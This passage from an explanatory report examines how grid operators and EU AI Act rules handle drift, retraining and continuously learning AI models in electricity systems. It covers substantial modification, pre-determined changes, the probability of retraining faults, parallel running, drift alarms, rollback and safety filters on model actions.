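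A model that learns continuously may change within hours of staff testing it, and there may be no version number to authorise.

| Change | NERC's standards | EU AI Act, for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Visible only through results, or a company's own quality checks | Provider must monitor performance and keep it consistent |
| Scheduled retraining | Probably no change record | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance |
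| Vendor update | Change record for a new program version, probably not for a new model file | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance |
| Continuous learning | Probably no change record | No new assessment for changes fixed in advance |

### How quickly forecasts become less accurate

*An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of AI in small local grids, distinguishes two causes of model errors, changes in the inputs and changes in the relationship between the inputs and the result. A heatwave hotter than any in the training data changes the inputs, and a monitor can detect it in the weather forecast before the model makes a mistake. New rooftop solar panels change the relationship, which a monitor can detect only by comparing predictions with what happened.

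Suppose households in one area add 20 MW of solar panels a month, and each month's additions produce 14 MW at noon on a clear day. A fixed model that doesn't account for the new panels would overpredict demand at that hour by 14 MW after one month and by almost 200 MW after 14 months. An equally large error in the opposite direction took the area in the earlier example outside NERC's balancing limit.

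A sudden change can do the same damage in days. After PJM's weekday peaks fell 10.4% in the spring of 2020, a model that kept predicting the old level would have overestimated peaks by about 11.6%. Many forecasting models use recent demand as an input and would have corrected part of that error automatically.

The best measure of drift would be the monthly error of one unchanged model, but grid companies seldom publish it. ERCOT's published errors, for example, cover a typical week. *DriftGuard* (2026) provides such figures for forecasts of demand for goods in supply chains. A mild shift in the data raised the average error from 4.8% to 12.6% of demand, and retraining reduced it to 6.9%. After a severe shift the error reached 21.7%, and retraining reduced it only to 9.8%. These percentages don't apply to electricity, but retraining would probably leave some of the added error there too, because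 a new model has few examples of the new conditions to learn from.

How soon retraining helps also depends on which data it uses. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trains new models every month on two German datasets so that they can adapt. It holds back the latest month to check the model and trains on everything before that, so the training data miss a change that began three weeks ago. With ERCOT's ten-day window, by contrast, a tenth of the training data reflects a lasting change after one day, and half does after five.

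The AI Act sets no numerical limit on how much a high-risk system's performance may decline. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements as demanding resilience against disruptions to performance. Under that interpretation, a detector that once caught 99% of dangerous swings and now catches 90% would be hard to defend. But retraining it to restore its accuracy may require a new assessment, because retraining also changes the system.

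### When a change requires a new assessment

The Act requires a new assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A planned change therefore does not require a new assessment, but the system must still comply afterwards.

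The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. These examples give little guidance on a retrained model, which may run on the same computer and have the same structure.

Suppose retraining raises the share of swings the detector catches from 99% to 99.5% but also raises false alarms from nine a day to 40. Staff who get 40 false alarms a day may stop looking at them, which affects compliance with the human oversight requirement. If nobody planned for this change, it is probably a substantial modification. Retraining that only raised the catch rate from 99% to 99.1% would probably be routine.

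A company can also change a system's behaviour without retraining it. The grid company might use a vendor-supplied menu to raise the alarm threshold, cutting false alarms from nine a day to two. The code and parameters stay the same, but the detector now misses more swings. CERRE treats a similar adjustment to recruitment software as a grey area. If raising the threshold did count as a substantial modification, the grid company would become the provider. The vendor could prevent this by assessing a range of thresholds at the start. CERRE points out that providers have a strategic choice, because a narrow first assessment leaves more of the work to whoever changes the system later.

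The definition works least well when several tools depend on each other. In CERRE's example, an update makes a hospital's risk-scoring system more accurate, but a second system calibrated to the old scores gets worse. Something similar could happen on a grid. Suppose a forecasting model always predicts 300 MW too much in the evening, and a second model that schedules power stations was trained to subtract 300 MW. If the vendor corrects the forecasting model, the scheduling model still subtracts 300 MW and leaves the area 300 MW short. It would be hard to say which model had undergone a substantial modification, because the forecasting model improved and the scheduling model did not change.

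A provider that has to reassess a grid system may not have to repeat every test. CERRE notes that under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect. The detector, for example, might need new tests of missed swings and false alarms but no new cybersecurity tests.

The European Commission has to write guidelines on substantial modification, according to its *Article 96* page, and in June 2026 CERRE still described them as forthcoming. CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and do not count as substantial, and to leave most routine updates outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series, and such companies would benefit from light treatment of updates, although the author takes sole responsibility for the paper. CERRE's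 most useful suggestion for grids is a periodic check of whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, which would add to companies' work.

### Changes fixed in advance

Article 43(4) contains the exception for systems that continue to learn in service. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. A model that engineers retrain by hand every Sunday may not count as continuing to learn, but this probably matters little because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

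It is harder to say what determining a change in advance means. Nobody can write down next month's parameters, because they depend on next month's data. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) say they know of no technique for calculating a limit on how far a model's behaviour might move after a given amount of further training, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Their study is mainly about general-purpose models, but they make the same point about deep learning in general.

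If the exception required an exact prediction, hardly any neural network would qualify. It is more workable to read it as requiring the provider to fix the limits and the procedure for changes. For the detector, the provider could state that the parameters may change but the inputs may not, that every version must catch at least 99% of a fixed set of recorded and simulated swings, and that false alarms must stay below ten a day. A version that fails would never enter service. CERRE likewise expects changes to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. This reading requires a test that anyone can run instead of an impossible prediction, but it works only as well as the test does. The provider of a grid system also approves its own limits, whereas in the United States the Food and Drug Administration must approve the comparable plans from medical device makers.

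Even this test is hard to apply to software that learns continuously, because the software may change between tests. The provider could instead let a copy of the detector learn in the background, then test it and move its parameters into the live detector once a day. This amounts to daily retraining, which is probably the better design for a safety function.

Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must also eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. A demand forecaster is probably not high-risk, so the duty would not apply to it, but it can develop a feedback loop much as the stability detector can. Suppose it predicts 1,000 MW of flexible demand at 5 p.m., the system operator warns of a shortage, and 400 MW switches off. The meters record 600 MW. After ten such days,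 the model may predict 600 MW on an evening when nobody issues a warning and demand stays at 1,000 MW, leaving the area 400 MW short. Marking the evenings with warnings in the data would help here too.

### Systems already in use

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk infrastructure systems start on 2 December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), they apply to a system already in service only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold a single detector in November 2027 could keep selling that model for years without assessing it, as long as the design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a state-owned grid company would need to find out whether it counts as a public authority.

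The European Commission's *Recital 177* page equates a significant change with a substantial modification. That definition is hard to apply to an older system, because a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment, and the older system never had one. A vendor could argue that weekly retraining changes the parameters but not the design, meaning the network's structure, inputs and training method. An authority could reply that the parameters determine what the detector does. The amended article refers only to design, so the vendor probably has the stronger argument if it retrains on the same kind of data. Every parameter in its detector could then be different by 2030 without anyone having assessed the detector under the Act.

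The exemption also gives companies a reason to keep old models. A detector might catch 99% of dangerous swings in 2027 but only 90% in 2031, because wind farms have replaced many of the local power stations. The company would take on the full set of duties if it switched to a better design, but would have none under these provisions if it kept the old detector. The Commission could weaken that incentive by stating in its guidelines that retraining a model to restore accuracy, with the same inputs and structure, is not a significant change.

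### Fifty-two versions a year

Retraining corrects drift, but every new version is another chance to introduce a fault. Suppose each version has an independent 1% chance of a fault that the tests miss. The chance that all 52 versions in a year are sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself 52 times, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one fault is

$$1 - 0.99^{52} \approx 41\%$$

It is tempting to conclude that weekly retraining is 41 times as dangerous as yearly retraining. But if each fault lasts only until the next version replaces it, the expected time with a faulty model is the same at any frequency:

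| Retraining | Versions a year | Chance of at least one faulty version | Expected share of the year with a faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Quarterly | 4 | 4% | 1% |
| Monthly | 12 | 11% | 1% |
| Weekly | 52 | 41% | 1% |
| Daily | 365 | 97% | 1% |

Frequent retraining produces more faulty versions of a model, but each is in use for less time. This is usually an improvement for a forecasting model, which might give bad forecasts for a week instead of a year. But if a controller could black out a city with its first bad action, the number of faulty versions matters more than how long each one is in use.

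The faults may also not be independent. If a broken sensor corrupts the training data every week, all 52 versions can have the same fault. The chance of a fault in the year could then be much lower than 41%, but retraining would not remove the fault.

If a utility retrains a model weekly, bringing the yearly chance of a fault getting past the tests down to 5% would mean that only about one version in 1,000 could pass with a fault. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 consecutive versions without a fault, or 58 years. A utility therefore cannot rely on the tests alone and needs ways to limit the harm from a faulty version.

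### Change plans and parallel running

A change plan sets out in advance what may change in a model, which tests a new version must pass and who can stop it. A utility and its vendor could agree on a plan even where no law requires one. The owner of a remedial action scheme could submit the plan with the scheme's design, so that the reliability coordinator would review the retraining procedure as well as the first version of the model.

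The plan should compare each weekly version with the one the provider originally assessed, as well as with the previous week's. If each version may catch 0.1 percentage points fewer swings than the one before, a detector that starts at 99% could fall to 93.8% after a year without failing a test. Even a good plan covers only the failures its writers thought to test for.

Parallel running, in which the new version receives live data while the old one stays in use, can expose some of the rest. Like the monitoring mode that PSRC suggests for relays, it is better at finding false alarms than dangers the model misses, because dangerous events are rare. A grid with three dangerous swings a year has only about a 6% chance of one in a given week. Staff can partly make up for this by running each version on a fixed library of past emergencies. This would show, for example, that a model trained on ten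 mild days could no longer handle an ice storm. The library becomes less informative if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

Parallel running cannot show how control-room operators will respond to the new version's output or whether it will create a feedback loop, because nobody acts on that output. Giving the new version control of a few local lines would provide better evidence, but in Europe this might count as putting the modified system into service. CERRE describes the same uncertainty for software companies that send some of their users to a new version. The Act has a separate route for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, with a testing plan, registration and supervision by the authorities.

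### Drift alarms and going back

A company can retrain a model on fixed dates or only when an alarm signals drift. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) calls these periodic and informed retraining. Waiting for an alarm can mean fewer new versions, and so fewer chances of a new fault. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tested this approach on forecasts of computing capacity and found that it cut the time spent on retraining with little loss of accuracy, though monthly retraining did better for some kinds of data. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) uses electricity consumption data to test a method that looks for abrupt changes in the inputs and retrains only for the periods they affect.

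In DriftGuard's supply-chain tests, a combination of alarms found 97.8% of the drift, after an average of 4.2 days. An alarm based only on forecast errors found 92% and took 12 days. The combination also triggered an unnecessary retraining about once a month. If each new version has a 1% chance of a hidden fault, there is an 11% chance that at least one of those 12 extra versions a year has one.

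A four-day delay hardly matters when the cause is rooftop solar, but an ice storm may be over by then. Alarms based on errors also require comparing the model's output with the correct answer. That answer is available within a day for a demand forecaster, but only about three times a year for a detector of dangerous swings, so the detector could lose much of its accuracy before the alarm had enough cases to show a trend.

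When a new version of a model causes problems, the quickest fix is often to reload the previous one. This requires a saved copy, a program that can still run it and someone on shift with the authority to switch. Software that learns continuously has no previous version unless the company saves one at regular intervals. If a vendor hosts the model, it may already have deleted the old version. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust but does not require them.

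Reverting to an earlier version of a model does not help with drift, because the older version is even more out of date. In April 2020, a demand model trained on data through February would have been worse than one trained through March. If every version has learned from the same corrupted data, the company needs a different method, such as a simple forecast based on last week's demand. Someone also has to notice a fault before the company can revert the model, and they are least likely to notice when the model fails to give a warning.

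### A filter on the model's actions

For closed-loop control, engineers can put a fixed program between the changing model and the equipment. This safety filter lets an action through if it respects the grid's limits and otherwise replaces it with the nearest action that does:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{model} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x,u) \le 0 \ \text{for every limit } i$$

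Here $u_{model}$ is the action the model proposes, $u^*$ is the action the filter sends, and $x$ is the estimated condition of the grid. Each $g_i$ represents one limit, such as a line's rating, and is positive when the action would violate that limit. The filter stays the same when the model changes, so engineers can assess it once and reassess it only when the limits or the grid change.

Suppose a line carries 850 MW and has a limit of 900 MW. The model proposes drawing 60 MW from battery A and 40 MW from battery B. Each megawatt from A adds 0.8 MW to the line and each from B adds 0.4 MW, so the line would carry 914 MW. The nearest permitted action is 46 MW from A and 33 MW from B, which brings the line to 900 MW.

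The line is now safe, but the batteries supply 21 MW less than the model specified. If the grid needs the full 100 MW, engineers have to add that condition, and the answer becomes 25 MW from A and 75 MW from B. If B can supply only 50 MW, no action satisfies every condition, and the company needs a fallback. A filter enforces only the limits written into it. To meet the N-1 rule, for example, it would have to check both the present flows and those that would follow the loss of each important line.

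The filter also relies on the state estimate. If the estimate is 850 MW but the line is carrying 880 MW, an approved action that adds 50 MW takes the line to 930 MW. Unlike a limiter that can only block commands, this filter can sometimes correct a failure to act, because doing nothing may itself break a limit. But it cannot fix a plan that respects every limit now and leaves the batteries empty for the evening peak. It also does not help with missed warnings or bad forecasts, because they are not actions on equipment.

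A good filter can also hide drift. If the model gets worse and the filter corrects it more often, the lines stay within their limits and nobody sees a problem. The company should therefore count the corrections, since a rise from two a week to 30 would be a useful warning even before an accident.

### Trials of reinforcement learning

The controllers that most need such a filter are those that learn by trial and error, and the best-known tests of them have been run in simulators. RTE, the French transmission system operator, has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. In the 2020 edition, programs had to keep a simulated grid running for a week at a time, in five-minute steps, mainly by switching lines and rearranging connections at substations. One of the two contests used a grid of 36 substations on which lines failed without warning. The other used 118 substations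 and varied the share of renewable power, which imitates one cause of drift fairly well.

A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both contests, but its program did not keep the grid running in every test. The design resembled a safety filter. A neural network suggested possible actions, and a conventional simulation checked them before the program chose one. In the competition, that simulation closely matched the test grid. A real control room's model has wrong line ratings and lacks data where meters are missing, so the same check would be less reliable there.

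HADREC, the American emergency-control project, worked on cutting power to some customers within seconds to stop voltage from collapsing. Its researchers tested a learning method on two standard simulated grids, with 39 and 300 connection points, and published the results in 2022. The method learned faster and more consistently than a common alternative and coped with faults that were not in its training. Both grids are much smaller than a regional system, which can have many thousands of connection points.

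Both trials show that a learned controller can handle situations it did not meet in training, at least when they resemble the simulator's other cases. Neither tested a controller that kept learning while running a real grid, so they don't estimate how often retraining would introduce a dangerous fault. A system operator could begin to collect that evidence by letting a controller retrain and propose actions on live data while disconnected from the equipment, and recording how often a filter would have had to correct each version.
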